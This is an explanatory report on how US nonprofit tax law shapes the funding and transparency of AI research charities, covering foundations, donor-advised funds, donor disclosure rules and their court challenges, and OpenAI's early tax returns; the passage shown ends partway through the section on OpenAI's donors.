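# Nonprofit Transparency, Donor Influence and Private Foundations in AI Research Funding

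## The kinds of organisation that fund and carry out AI research

Much research on artificial intelligence, and most research on how to make it safe, has depended on a few rich donors. Their money has usually reached researchers through American nonprofits: charities, private foundations, and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity funded by gifts from Elon Musk and others, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. Many of the institutes that study the dangers of AI get most of their money from one or two funders.

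These organisations get large tax breaks under American law and accept duties in return, such as publishing yearly tax returns and preventing insiders from taking the money for themselves. How heavy the duties are depends on legal form, so two institutes can do the same research with money from the same person and face quite different rules. These differences affect what outsiders can find out about a gift, how much say the donor keeps after making it, and who can step in if the organisation drifts from its purpose.

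### Public charity or private foundation

The basic form is the 501(c)(3) organisation, named after the section of the tax code that exempts it from income tax. It must pursue charitable, educational or scientific purposes (or one of a few others, such as religion), and it has no owners to receive profits. AI research normally fits under science or education. Donors can generally deduct their gifts from their taxable income, so the public bears part of the cost. In a New York Times report republished by The Salt Lake Tribune (2024), tax experts estimated that Musk's gifts of Tesla shares to his own foundation in 2021 and 2022 might have saved him as much as $2 billion in tax.

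Every 501(c)(3) organisation is a private foundation unless it can show that it fits one of the categories of public charity. *Instructions for Form 990-PF*, the guide to private foundations' yearly return from the Internal Revenue Service (the US federal tax agency), defines them this way. Churches, schools and hospitals are public charities because of what they are, however few donors they have, so a university keeps that status even if a single billionaire pays for its whole AI laboratory. Medical research organisations that work with a hospital have a category of their own, and so do agricultural research organisations that work with certain colleges.

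An independent AI institute has no such category. It can attach itself to an existing public charity as a "supporting organisation", which means giving that charity a real say in its affairs, or it can qualify through the sources of its money. Most take the second course, and for them everything turns on a calculation called the public support test. (A variant exists for charities that live largely on fees for their work.)

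### The public support test

The test is a fraction that a charity calculates over the current tax year and the four before it. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) set out the steps.

The bottom of the fraction is total support, which is the sum of the charity's gifts, grants and membership fees, its interest, dividends and rents, and its net income from any unrelated business. Total support excludes what the charity earned from its own charitable work and any gains from selling investments.

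The numerator is the part of the charity's total support that counts as public. Government money and grants from other publicly supported charities count in full. Gifts from any other donor, whether a person, a company or a private foundation, count only up to 2 per cent of total support, and the charity has to treat a donor, the donor's spouse, certain relatives and the companies they control as one donor. The charity leaves any amount above the cap out of the numerator but includes it in the denominator, so a very large gift lowers the percentage.

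A charity passes the public support test if at least one third of its support counts as public, and it then keeps its status for the following year as well. If all its money comes from large donors, it needs at least seventeen unrelated donors, because each one's gifts count only up to 2 per cent of total support and sixteen would reach only 32 per cent.

A charity that gets less than one third but at least 10 per cent of its support from the public can still argue that the "facts and circumstances" make it a public charity. The IRS looks at whether the charity continuously raises funds from the public, whether its board represents broad public interests, and whether it provides services or facilities directly to the public. This is a matter of judgement, and the charity makes its case on its own return. If its public support is below 10 per cent, it cannot make this argument, and it becomes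 a private foundation from the start of that tax year unless it still qualifies on the previous year's result or fits another category.

Take a charity with $100 million of support over the five years. One donor gave $80 million, and small donors, none of whom exceeded the cap, gave the other $20 million. The cap is 2 per cent of $100 million, or $2 million, so the large donor's $80 million counts as $2 million:

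$$\frac{\$2\text{m} + \$20\text{m}}{\$100\text{m}} = 22\%$$

The charity misses the one-third threshold and has to rely on facts and circumstances.

Two provisions soften the test. A new charity does not have to report the calculation in its first five years, though the IRS advises it to keep a private copy because the figures will count in the sixth. An institute with one dominant donor can therefore operate as a public charity for several years before the test affects its status. A charity can also exclude an "unusual grant" from both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. This is an unexpectedly large gift from a disinterested person that the charity attracted through its public character and that would otherwise endanger its status. The public return shows the amount of the grant but not the donor's name. A founder who sits on the board would have difficulty qualifying as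 disinterested.

### What changes when the gift comes through a donor-advised fund

Suppose the same donor first puts the $80 million into a donor-advised fund and then recommends that the fund grant it to the charity. The legal donor is then the sponsoring organisation, the public charity that runs the fund. If that sponsor is publicly supported, as the large ones are, the 2 per cent cap does not apply and all $80 million counts as public support. The charity's public support rises from 22 per cent to 100 per cent, although the same person supplied the money and chose the charity.

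The donor need not even send the whole sum that way. About a seventh of it is enough:

| How the $80 million arrives | Counted from the large donor | Counted from small donors | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directly | $2 million | $20 million | 22% |
| $11.4 million through a fund, the rest directly | $13.4 million | $20 million | 33.4% |
| All through a fund | $80 million | $20 million | 100% |

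The IRS has known about this since at least 2017, when it and the Treasury wrote in *Notice 2017-73* that they were considering new regulations to stop donors from using the funds to avoid the taxes on private foundations. As The National Law Review described the plan, a charity would have had to trace each grant back to the person who paid into the fund and apply the 2 per cent cap to that person. The figure in the example would have gone back to 22 per cent. *Case Made for Jettisoning Proposal to Change Public Support Regulation*, an article in a newsletter on nonprofit law, reports that the Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, urged the IRS to withdraw the idea as unconstitutional and inconsistent with existing law. It also confirms that under current law such a grant counts in full as public support.

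The plan was on the government's list of tax guidance to work on in 2024–2025, but the accounting firm EY (2025) reported that the 2025–2026 list omitted it and that it was unclear whether work would continue. The IRS instructions for 2025 still exempt grants from publicly supported charities from the cap, with no exception for donor-advised funds, so donors can still avoid the cap by giving through these funds.

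Whether a grant from a donor-advised fund should count as the sponsor's or the donor's depends on who really makes the gift. The tax code defines a donor-advised fund as one that the sponsoring organisation owns and controls, and the sponsor can refuse a donor's recommendation. On that view, the grant is the sponsor's, and counting it as the donor's would ignore a real transfer of ownership. But sponsors rarely refuse, and the New York Times report in The Salt Lake Tribune described one such account as a fund over which Musk "retains effective control". If that description fits most accounts, the public support test measures the route the money took more than how broadly the charity is supported.

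### The rules that bind private foundations

Nonprofits that avoid private foundation status do so because of taxes and prohibitions that Congress enacted in 1969, when legislators worried that rich families were using foundations to shelter wealth and keep control of companies. Public charities are exempt from some of these rules and face milder versions of others.

A private foundation that mainly makes grants must distribute about 5 per cent of its investment assets each year, in grants and the reasonable costs of making them. It has until the end of the following year to make up a shortfall. After that, it owes a penalty of 30 per cent of the amount still undistributed, and a further tax of 100 per cent if it still does not distribute the money. Public charities have no payout requirement.

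The Musk Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for 2024 shows how the rule works in practice. The calculation starts with the average value of the foundation's assets over the year, $9.05 billion, and subtracts 1.5 per cent for cash needed to run the foundation. Five per cent of the remainder is $445.5 million, and small adjustments bring the required payout to $446.2 million. Because the shares it held rose steeply late in the year, the foundation's assets stood at $14.7 billion on 31 December, and the required payout was only about 3 per cent of that amount.

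The foundation has fallen short of its required giving for years. The New York Times report in The Salt Lake Tribune put the shortfall at $41 million for 2021, $234 million for 2022 and $421 million for 2023. In 2023 it gave away $236 million, just enough to cover the 2022 shortfall and avoid the penalty, which left almost nothing toward the $424 million required for 2023. It gave $102 million to a school on 28 December, days before the deadline. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the paper that the foundation was meeting "the bare minimum to avoid penalties".

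In 2024 the foundation again put most of its giving, $421.8 million of $474.4 million, towards the previous year's shortfall, which spared it a penalty of roughly $127 million. The remaining $52.6 million counted towards the 2024 requirement, leaving $393.6 million to make up in 2025. The foundation gave away nearly $400 million that year, as Tronco reported in *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week on his $16 billion foundation* (2026). If the money again went to the oldest shortfall first, almost all of it covered 2024. Tronco points out that one year's giving cannot show whether the foundation met the rule, since it has another year to catch up. A foundation can apparently stay about a year behind indefinitely without breaking the law, and it benefits considerably from the delay while its assets are growing quickly.

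Musk's foundation is an extreme case, but other large foundations have also missed the minimum payout by more than $100 million. In 2022, three fell short by more than his did.

The payout rule also places few limits on where the money goes. In 2024 the Musk Foundation gave $370 million, 78 per cent of its grants, to The Foundation, a nonprofit that Musk set up to run a school in Bastrop, Texas. The Musk Foundation's return lists that nonprofit as a public charity, a status a school can have regardless of who funds it. Another $35 million went to Fidelity Charitable, a sponsor of donor-advised funds. On the same return, the Musk Foundation reported paying into a fund over which it or one of its insiders had advisory privileges. Such a payment counts towards the 5 per cent even if the fund then holds the money for years.

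**Tax on investment income.** Private foundations pay a 1.39 per cent tax on their net investment income (interest, dividends, rents and gains on assets they sell). They do not pay it on gains in the value of shares they still hold. The Musk Foundation owed $286,195 on $20.6 million of such income in 2024, although it held corporate stock worth $14.1 billion that it carried on its books at $5.7 million. Public charities do not pay this tax, but a separate one applies to the endowments of the richest private universities.

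Under the ban on self-dealing, a private foundation may not sell to, buy from, lend to, borrow from or rent from its insiders, or give them its assets. These insiders, legally called "disqualified persons", include the foundation's large contributors and managers, their family members, and companies in which these people hold a big enough share. With narrow exceptions, such as reasonable pay for professional work, the ban applies even when the deal favours the foundation. For example, a foundation that funds AI research could not buy computing time at half price from a company that its main donor controls, though it could accept the time for free.

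Public charities face a weaker rule, which lets them do business with insiders at a fair price. If an insider gets more than the charity received in return, the tax applies only to the excess. Charities usually protect themselves by having directors with no stake in the deal approve it based on comparable prices. Neither rule stops a foundation from making grants to another charity run by the donor's associates, which is how Musk's school could receive most of his foundation's money.

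The excess business holdings rule generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20 per cent of a business's voting stock, or 35 per cent if outsiders have effective control of the business. A foundation may always keep a stake of up to 2 per cent. If a gift takes it over the limit, it normally has five years to sell the excess, and the IRS can allow five more for unusually large or complex holdings. So if a founder who owns 60 per cent of an AI company gives a sixth of that stake to a family foundation, the foundation has to sell most of the gift.

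Ordinary public charities face no equivalent limit, although Congress later extended the rule to donor-advised funds and some supporting organisations. Of all these rules, this one matters most for a charity that controls an AI company, which is why the OpenAI Foundation's classification is so important.

**Lobbying and campaigning.** A private foundation pays a tax on any money it spends to influence legislation. It may publish non-partisan policy analysis, and it may give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. A public charity can lobby if this is not a substantial part of its activities. It can choose to replace that vague standard with a fixed scale of spending limits, which tops out at $1 million a year. Neither kind of organisation may support or oppose a candidate for office.

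The same part of the law restricts two kinds of grant that funders of AI research often want to make. Before a private foundation gives individuals grants for study or research, it needs the IRS to approve its method of choosing them. If it funds a body that is not a charity, such as a company, it has to monitor and report on how the recipient spends the money, a duty called "expenditure responsibility". Public charities can make both kinds of grant with much less paperwork, so some foundations find it easier to fund a public charity to choose and pay the researchers.

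### Other channels

A donor who does not want to set up a foundation, or who wants to do things a foundation cannot, can choose from several other forms.

The donor-advised fund, an account held by a sponsoring charity, is the simplest kind. The donor takes the tax deduction when the money goes in and can recommend grants at any later time. Federal law does not require the account to pay out any money each year, and the account files no tax return of its own. The sponsor reports its grants, but its return does not show which account paid for each grant. Tronco reported that Musk's foundation put another $20 million into such a fund in 2025.

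A new research group that has no tax exemption yet, or does not want the trouble of running a separate organisation, can use a fiscal sponsor. This is an existing charity that receives gifts on the group's behalf, usually for a percentage fee. In the most common arrangement, the group is legally a project of the sponsor, which employs the staff and is responsible for the spending. Donors can deduct their gifts at once. However, the group's accounts are combined with those of the sponsor, which may host hundreds of unrelated projects, so outsiders cannot pick out the group's finances.

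Some very rich donors use a limited liability company (LLC), the same form that many small businesses use. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose it for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015. The owners get a tax deduction only when the company gives money to a charity, not when they put money into the company, but they keep full control. The company can invest in start-ups, pay for lobbying, support political causes and hold as much of any business as it likes. It publishes no annual return and is the least visible to the public of all these forms.

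The last form, the 501(c)(4) or "social welfare" organisation, can lobby without limit and can take part in election campaigns so long as that is not its main activity. It pays no income tax, but donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions. Groups that want to change AI policy often run a 501(c)(3) for research and a 501(c)(4) for advocacy, sometimes with the same staff and offices. The 501(c)(3) may not subsidise the campaigning, so the two have to keep separate accounts.

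### Who enforces the rules

The IRS regulates charities at the federal level. It can impose the taxes described above and, in serious cases, revoke an organisation's exemption. A private foundation that fails to file its return three years running loses its exemption automatically. The agency relies heavily on what organisations report about themselves, and because tax law makes its audits confidential, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it is looking into a complaint. It is also part of an administration whose members may themselves run foundations. In November 2024, after Donald Trump had chosen Musk to help lead an effort to cut the federal government, Musk asked his followers on X whether the IRS's budget should increase, stay the same, decrease or be "deleted", and they chose "deleted". At the time, his foundation had until the end of the year to distribute the $421 million it was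 short.

A charity holds its assets for a stated purpose, and the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, represents the public's interest in that purpose. Private foundations must send copies of their federal returns to the attorneys general of the states where they register; Musk's foundation reports to Texas. An attorney general can demand records, sue directors who misuse charitable money, ask a court to remove them, and challenge a sale or restructuring that would divert assets from the charity's purpose. These powers go further than those of the IRS, which can tax a charity or end its exemption but cannot replace its board. How much each office uses them depends on its budget and interest, and many have only a few lawyers for all the charities in the state. Members of the public usually cannot bring such a case themselves, and even donors often lack standing, the legal right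 to bring a particular claim.

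## Whose donors are made public

An AI institute's tax return is usually the first place to look for its funders, because federal law makes most tax-exempt organisations publish one every year. Private foundations file Form 990-PF and have to publish their donors' names. Public charities file Form 990 and give the names of their large donors to the IRS, but may withhold them from everyone else.

### The two returns compared

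| | Form 990 (public charities) | Form 990-PF (private foundations) |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Amounts of large gifts, without names | Names, addresses and amounts |
| Grants to US organisations | Each recipient of more than $5,000, with amount and purpose | Each recipient, with amount and purpose |
| Grants abroad | Regions and amounts, without names | Names, addresses and amounts |
| Grants to individuals | Number of people and total paid | Each person's name and amount |
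| Salaries | All directors and officers, other key employees above $150,000, and the five best-paid remaining staff above $100,000 | All directors and officers, and the five best-paid other staff above $50,000 |
| Investments | Mostly totals by broad type | Each holding of shares or bonds |
| Transactions with insiders | Loans, grants and larger business deals, with the insider's name | Yes-or-no answers about the dealings that the self-dealing ban covers |
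| Governing documents | A description of important changes | A copy of any changes |
| On request | Three years of returns, the application for exemption and the IRS's letters about it | The same |

Form 990-PF reveals more in almost every row. The rows on grants matter for AI research because its funders often support individual researchers and groups outside the United States. A private foundation must publish the name and address of every foreign recipient, as the Council on Foundations explains in *Nonprofit Reporting Requirements*, while a public charity can leave them out. A private foundation must also name the AI researchers who receive its fellowships, which a public charity with the same programme does not have to do.

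Transactions with insiders are the exception. A public charity may do business with its directors but has to describe the larger deals, while a foundation mainly has to confirm that it made no prohibited ones.

Both kinds of organisation must also show certain documents to anyone who asks. For private foundations, the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* lists the application for exemption, its supporting documents and the IRS's letters. The application normally contains the original charter and bylaws. Federal law does not require either kind of organisation to disclose later versions, so a reader who wants the current bylaws may have to look in a state registry or ask the organisation to share them voluntarily.

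Some recipients of AI funding file no return. Churches and public universities are exempt, and most charities that take in less than $50,000 a year file only a short electronic notice. If a private foundation pays for an AI laboratory at a public university, the grant appears in the federal record only on the foundation's return.

### Schedule B

Both returns include an attachment, Schedule B, that lists the organisation's large donors. Congress introduced this requirement in 1969, in the same law that created the private foundation rules (Duquette, Kanter and Karol, *“B” is for “Big Gifts”*, 2026). The threshold is $5,000 from one donor in a year, and the organisation may ignore separate gifts of less than $1,000 when it adds up the total (IRS, *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)*, 2024). For each donor, the organisation enters a name, an address, the total given and whether the gift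 was in cash or property.

A charity that passes the one-third public support test has to list only donors who gave at least $5,000 and more than 2 per cent of the year's contributions. In the IRS's example, a charity with $700,000 in contributions has a threshold of $14,000, so it leaves out a donor who gave $11,000. An AI institute that raised $20 million would list only donors who gave more than $400,000. If it had failed the one-third test and kept its status through "facts and circumstances", it would have to list everyone who gave $5,000 or more. New charities may use the 2 per cent rule in their first five years.

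The public can read a private foundation's Schedule B in full. On a public charity's, donors' names and addresses are confidential, but the amounts and the descriptions of donated property are open to inspection unless they clearly identify the donor. A reader may therefore see how much an institute depends on one unnamed contributor, for example one who gave $6 million of the $8 million it received.

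The IRS collects donors' names because of the tax deduction. Donors can generally deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) organisation but not to a 501(c)(4), and the IRS (2022) tied the reporting duty to that difference when it defended the rule in court. The names can also help the agency check a charity's public support calculation, or see whether a company that received a favourable contract belongs to a large donor. Tax law forbids IRS staff to disclose the names.

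A charity may write "anonymous" on Schedule B only if it does not know who the donor is, even if the donor asked for privacy. The rule applies only to what the charity reports to the IRS, so institutions can still keep a donor's name out of their announcements and internal records, as MIT did with some of Jeffrey Epstein's gifts.

### Where the trail stops at a donor-advised fund

Suppose a software founder puts $10 million into an account at Fidelity Charitable, takes the deduction, and recommends that the whole sum go to an AI institute. The two charities' returns then treat the gift as follows:

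- The institute's Schedule B lists a $10 million gift from Fidelity Charitable, whose name the institute can remove from the public copy.
- Fidelity Charitable's Schedule B can leave the founder out, even on the IRS's copy. A sponsor that passes the one-third test lists only donors above 2 per cent of the year's contributions, so one that takes in $10 billion lists only those who gave more than $200 million.
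- Fidelity Charitable's public list of grants includes $10 million to the institute.
- Fidelity Charitable's return also gives the number of accounts it holds, their combined value, and the totals paid in and granted out.

The public can learn that Fidelity Charitable paid the institute. Neither charity's return connects the founder to the grant, so even the IRS cannot tell from the returns who chose the institute. The institute can properly list Fidelity Charitable, the sponsor, because it is the legal donor.

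Money that a private foundation gives through such a fund is slightly easier to trace, because the foundation has to report that it paid the sponsor, as the Musk Foundation did in 2024.

Sponsors sometimes use their legal control. In May 2026, several large sponsors stopped payments to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, after a federal indictment, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Raises Concerns Over Donor-Advised Fund Restrictions* (2026). Sixteen attorneys general urged them to evaluate the decision carefully. The sponsor named on a return therefore has real power over the grant, though it probably didn't choose the charity.

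### The 2020 regulation

The statute requires only 501(c)(3) organisations to give donors' names to the IRS, but for decades IRS regulations extended the duty to all other groups exempt under section 501(a), including the 501(c)(4) groups that lobby. In 2018 the IRS dropped that requirement in a notice. A federal court in Montana set the notice aside in July 2019 because the agency had not first asked for public comment. The IRS sought comments that September and received 8,387, most about donor names. In May 2020 it issued the change as a formal regulation, *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020).

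Supporters of the change feared leaks and harassment. Opponents argued that the names helped the IRS decide whom to audit, and that a group asked for its donors' names might destroy evidence. They also warned that special interests and foreigners could use such groups to influence elections secretly. The IRS replied that the names were useful mainly once an audit had begun, when it could ask for them and the group would already know that the IRS was examining it. It added that storing and redacting names cost money, and admitted that it had accidentally released some confidential information.

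Since then, only 501(c)(3) organisations and political organisations under section 527 of the tax code have had to report donors' names. Other groups enter "N/A" in place of each name, report the amount, and keep the names in case the IRS asks. If a donor pays for lobbying on AI policy through a 501(c)(4), neither the IRS nor the public learns the donor's name from the group's yearly filing. If the same donor gives directly to the group's 501(c)(3) research arm, the IRS learns the name, provided the gift exceeds the threshold.

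A few commenters wanted the IRS to free 501(c)(3) organisations too. It declined.

### *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*

States also regulate charities, and California used to require any charity that raised money there to file its unredacted Schedule B with the attorney general. Two charities refused: the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which promotes free markets, and the Thomas More Law Center, a conservative religious-liberty law firm. For years the state took no action against them, but after 2010 it stepped up enforcement and threatened to suspend their registrations. They sued under the First Amendment, which protects the right to associate with others.

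The trial went badly for California. As the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted, state officials testified that they rarely used Schedule B to audit or investigate charities. The foundation discovered nearly 2,000 confidential schedules that the state had posted on its website by mistake. One of the foundation's expert witnesses reached hundreds of thousands of other confidential documents by changing a digit in a web address. Both charities had received threats, and a contractor at the foundation's headquarters had written online that he could easily cut its chief executive's throat.

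In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down California's donor-reporting requirement for all charities. A demand for donors' names has to be "narrowly tailored" to an important government interest, meaning that the state may not collect much more than its purpose needs. The Court accepted that preventing charity fraud was important, but found a "dramatic mismatch" between that aim and a rule that collected names from tens of thousands of charities each year to catch a few wrongdoers. California could instead have sent a subpoena or an audit letter to the charities it suspected. The Court ruled this way even though the state had promised to keep the names private and the IRS already had them.

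Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by two colleagues. The majority had relied on *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), which stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of a civil rights organisation it was trying to drive out of the state. According to UC Law SF's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down California’s Charitable Donors Disclosure Law*, the dissenters argued that courts should not apply a standard from the Jim Crow era, with its fear of violence, in the same way to a very different setting.

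The evidence against California's system was strong. Another state might have shown that it used the names and kept them safe, but the Court's ruling gave other states little chance to make that case. California dropped its demand within days, according to *California Attorney General announces it will no longer require Schedule B*, and New York stopped collecting the schedules the same year. But New York had kept the old ones, and the Philanthropy Roundtable's *New York Attorney General’s Office Admits It Leaked Private Donor Information* reports that the attorney general's office later admitted posting some online.

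Attorneys general can still ask for the donor list of a charity they suspect, but they no longer routinely receive the lists that might have given them a reason for suspicion. They can still see the donors of private foundations, whose lists are public.

### The challenge to the IRS's own list

The decision left open whether the IRS may keep collecting donors' names. The Court had remarked that "revenue collection efforts and conferral of tax-exempt status" might raise different issues, and the IRS (2023) cited that remark when the Buckeye Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in Ohio, brought a First Amendment case against it. The government argued that a charity chooses to seek tax exemption and deductible gifts, so reporting its donors is a condition of a benefit. California's rule had applied to any charity that wanted to ask Californians for money.

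The Buckeye Institute's *Unprecedented Number of Groups (250) Across Political Spectrum* (2025) counted 250 organisations and individuals that filed briefs supporting the institute. They included several states, and the Iowa Attorney General (2025) argued from the states' experience that regulators could police charities without collecting every donor list. The IRS's 2020 reasoning also helped the challengers somewhat, since the agency had concluded that it could oversee lobbying groups well enough by asking for donors' names during an audit. The IRS has to answer that deductible gifts need closer checking.

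In November 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for the IRS. Brunson (2026), in *The Buckeye Institute and Donor Disclosure*, reports that the majority placed the donor-reporting requirement "squarely within this tax regulation context" and saw it as an incidental condition of policing tax exemption. It added that the institute could exercise its rights through an affiliate without 501(c)(3) status, but wanted both tax benefits without the reporting. The dissent complained that the majority had applied the most lenient standard of review. Brunson, a law professor, thinks on first reading that the result is right. He doubts the point about affiliates, because it would let the government restrict a right whenever a related organisation could exercise it.

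The ruling binds federal courts in four states, and courts elsewhere may disagree. *Taxpayer group sues IRS over donor lists* (Cohn, 2026) reports that an arm of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation filed its own suit in July 2026. Law360's *IRS Donor Reporting Rule Violates 1st Amendment, Court Told* describes a privacy group's similar argument before a federal court in Washington. If the challengers eventually win, the IRS will lose its yearly list of public charities' donors, but the public won't lose any information it has now.

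Congress has concentrated on foreign money. A 2024 bill, H.R. 8293, would have required exempt organisations to report total gifts from foreign nationals by country, and another, H.R. 8290, would have required public charities to name the recipients of their foreign grants. Neither became law. A House committee took up legislation on foreign funding again in July 2026 (Cohn, 2026, *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills*). The IRS has also proposed adding an item to Form 990 on leaders' convictions for fraud or terrorism (CBS News, *IRS proposal would force nonprofits to disclose fraud or terrorism convictions*). None of these proposals would identify the Americans who fund most AI research charities.

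### Privacy and disclosure

Supporters of donor privacy argue first that disclosure exposes donors to retaliation. People who give to an unpopular cause may lose customers or a job, or receive threats, and some will stop giving if they expect to be named. Groups on both the left and the right share this concern. The ACLU's *Brief Amici Curiae of the American Civil Liberties Union*, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund joined, supported the two conservative charities in *Bonta*. In AI policy, several nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI raised a similar objection when the company subpoenaed their funding records during its litigation with Musk.

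The free-speech group FIRE argues in *Buckeye Institute v. Internal Revenue Service* that a promise of confidentiality protects donors only if the government can keep it, noting that the IRS, California and New York have all released donor information by mistake. The Council on Foundations firmly opposes disclosing public charities' donors to the public but supports the current practice of reporting them privately to the federal government.

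Supporters of disclosure argue that because of the tax deduction, taxpayers bear part of the cost of a large gift and so have some claim to know who made it. Readers also need to know who the donor is to judge the work. If an institute's report recommends stricter rules for AI companies, it matters whether the institute's main donor owns shares in one of them or in a competitor. Official oversight is limited, so journalists and other researchers do much of the checking, and they need to know who the donors are to investigate conflicts of interest.

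The weight each side deserves depends on the size of the gift. Someone who gives $5,000 to a group with a hundred similar supporters has little influence over it and may have a lot to fear from being named. The public has a stronger interest in knowing who supplies most of an institute's budget, because that donor can end its work by leaving. This reasoning is already reflected in the law on private foundations, whose donors are made public however unpopular the foundation's causes are. An institute with one dominant donor can avoid this disclosure by qualifying as a public charity.

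A rule that identified only dominant donors would meet many of the privacy objections, but donors could easily avoid it by giving through a donor-advised fund. The institute would then truthfully name the fund's sponsor as the donor. To work, the rule would have to trace the money through the sponsor to the original donor, much as the Treasury's stalled plan for the public support test would have done.

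### What the confidential records show

Until recently, nobody had systematically studied the names on public charities' Schedule B. Duquette and Kanter, of the University of Southern California, could study them because Karol worked at the Treasury, and the team kept the data in a secure IRS system. Their paper covers electronic filings from 2010 to 2023. About half of all schedules were available electronically in 2010, and nearly all were from 2020, after Congress required electronic filing.

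The forms identify donors only by name and address, not by tax number, so the team had to work out each donor's type. They first picked out words that reliably indicated a type, then trained a program on the names containing those words. The program used the words in each remaining name to estimate whether the donor was an individual, a company, a government, or a foundation or donor-advised fund. It was right about 95 per cent of the time on names whose type the team already knew.

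For 2023, Duquette and colleagues counted $474 billion in large gifts to public charities:

| Type of donor | Total in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Governments | $208 billion |
| Foundations and donor-advised funds | $152 billion |
| Companies | $67 billion |
| Individuals, including bequests | $35 billion |
| Not classifiable | $12 billion |

Foundations and donor-advised funds gave more than four times as much as individuals gave directly. The team concludes that large gifts from individuals overwhelmingly pass through a foundation or a fund before they reach a working charity. The program could not separate private foundations from donor-advised funds because many sponsors of the funds have "foundation" in their names. Only private foundations publish their donors, so the study cannot show how much of the $152 billion came from people whose names the public could find.

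Large gifts also account for most of the money. In every category of donor, gifts of at least $1 million made up 70 per cent or more of the dollars, although only about 2 per cent of the gifts from individuals, companies and foundations were that large. In a separate database of donations to more than 23,000 charities, the team found that 0.36 per cent of donor–charity pairs involved more than $5,000 in 2023, and these accounted for 83 per cent of the dollars. The 83 per cent includes gifts from some donor-advised funds and other institutions, and the team estimates that the share for living individuals alone is about 75 per cent.

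These figures describe concentration across the sector. The paper does not report what share of each charity's income comes from its largest donor, so it cannot show how many charities would close if they lost that donor. It suggests that AI safety institutes are unusual among science charities in relying on private money. Governments supplied 79 per cent of the large gifts to charities classed under science and technology in 2023, and foundations and donor-advised funds supplied 15 per cent.

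### How to find a public charity's donors

Outsiders can often reconstruct part of a charity's undisclosed donor list from the grants that other organisations report. A private foundation must publish every grant it makes, so a researcher can search all foundations' grant lists for the charity's name. Public charities, including the sponsors of donor-advised funds, also list their larger US grants. The IRS releases electronic returns in bulk, and ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, publishes them in a free online database. Reporters have identified several of OpenAI's early donors this way.

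The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, has done the same on a large scale for universities. Its *SOURCE* contains over 1.6 million grants to more than 6,100 colleges and universities. Much of the work was matching names, since funders list Stanford under many names, including "Leland Stanford Junior University" and "Trustees of Stanford". A search for an AI institute has the same problem, so it should include the institute's former names and those of any fiscal sponsor, because grants went to the sponsor before the institute had its own tax exemption. Addresses help to exclude organisations with similar names.

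The researcher can then check these findings against the charity's own return. Suppose an institute reports $12 million in contributions, and its public Schedule B shows unnamed gifts of $5 million, $3 million, $2 million and $1.5 million. The researcher finds two foundations that list grants of $5 million and $3 million to the institute, and a donor-advised fund sponsor that lists one of $2 million. The amounts match, so the foundations are very probably the first two donors. The person behind the $2 million remains unknown, and the $1.5 million came from a source the search does not cover. The amounts do not always match, because a charity may record a three-year pledge all at once while the foundation reports each payment in the year it makes it.

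Individuals who give directly do not publish their gifts, and neither do companies, including the limited liability companies that some billionaires use for philanthropy. Foreign donors mostly file no American return. Money that passes through several charities can appear on several lists, so adding up the lists may count it more than once. More than half of the money in AEI's database came from universities' own support organisations or from other universities, and AEI hides those grants by default. A stated purpose such as "general support" does not show what the donor wanted.

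Coverage is patchy before 2020, when electronic filing was still optional for many organisations, and recent grants take a long time to appear. A foundation whose tax year ends in December has until the following November to file if it takes the usual extension, so a grant it made in January 2026 may not become public until November 2027.

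## What OpenAI's tax returns showed from 2016 to 2024

When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and their co-founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, they said that its backers had committed $1 billion. The first backers included Musk and Altman themselves, the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, and Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, according to 24 Канал's *До ChatGPT і мільярдів*, a Ukrainian news report. From 2016 to 2021 OpenAI reported donations of $133.2 million to the IRS, about 13 per cent of the announced sum. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* gives the figures for each year:

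| Year | Donations received | Spending | Assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.7 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $10.5 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $25.9 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $31.0 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | $21.4 million |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1.4 million | $20.0 million |
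| 2022 | $1,611 | $1.3 million | $18.8 million |
| 2023 | $5.0 million | $2.9 million | $22.7 million |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $7.8 million | $14.7 million |

The founders said in 2015 that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the first few years, so the low early totals do not by themselves show that anyone broke a promise. But the $1 billion figure was partly for appearances. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million, according to emails OpenAI published during its dispute with Musk (Fortune, 2024). Musk wanted to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever the others did not give. Donations ended up much closer to $100 million than to $1 billion.

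### Tracing the donors

OpenAI filed as a public charity, so the public copies of its returns did not name the people who gave these sums. They did list its directors, some of whom were donors or represented donors. Musk is listed until 21 February 2018, and Hoffman on the returns for 2019 through 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is listed from 2017 to 2021 because Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat.

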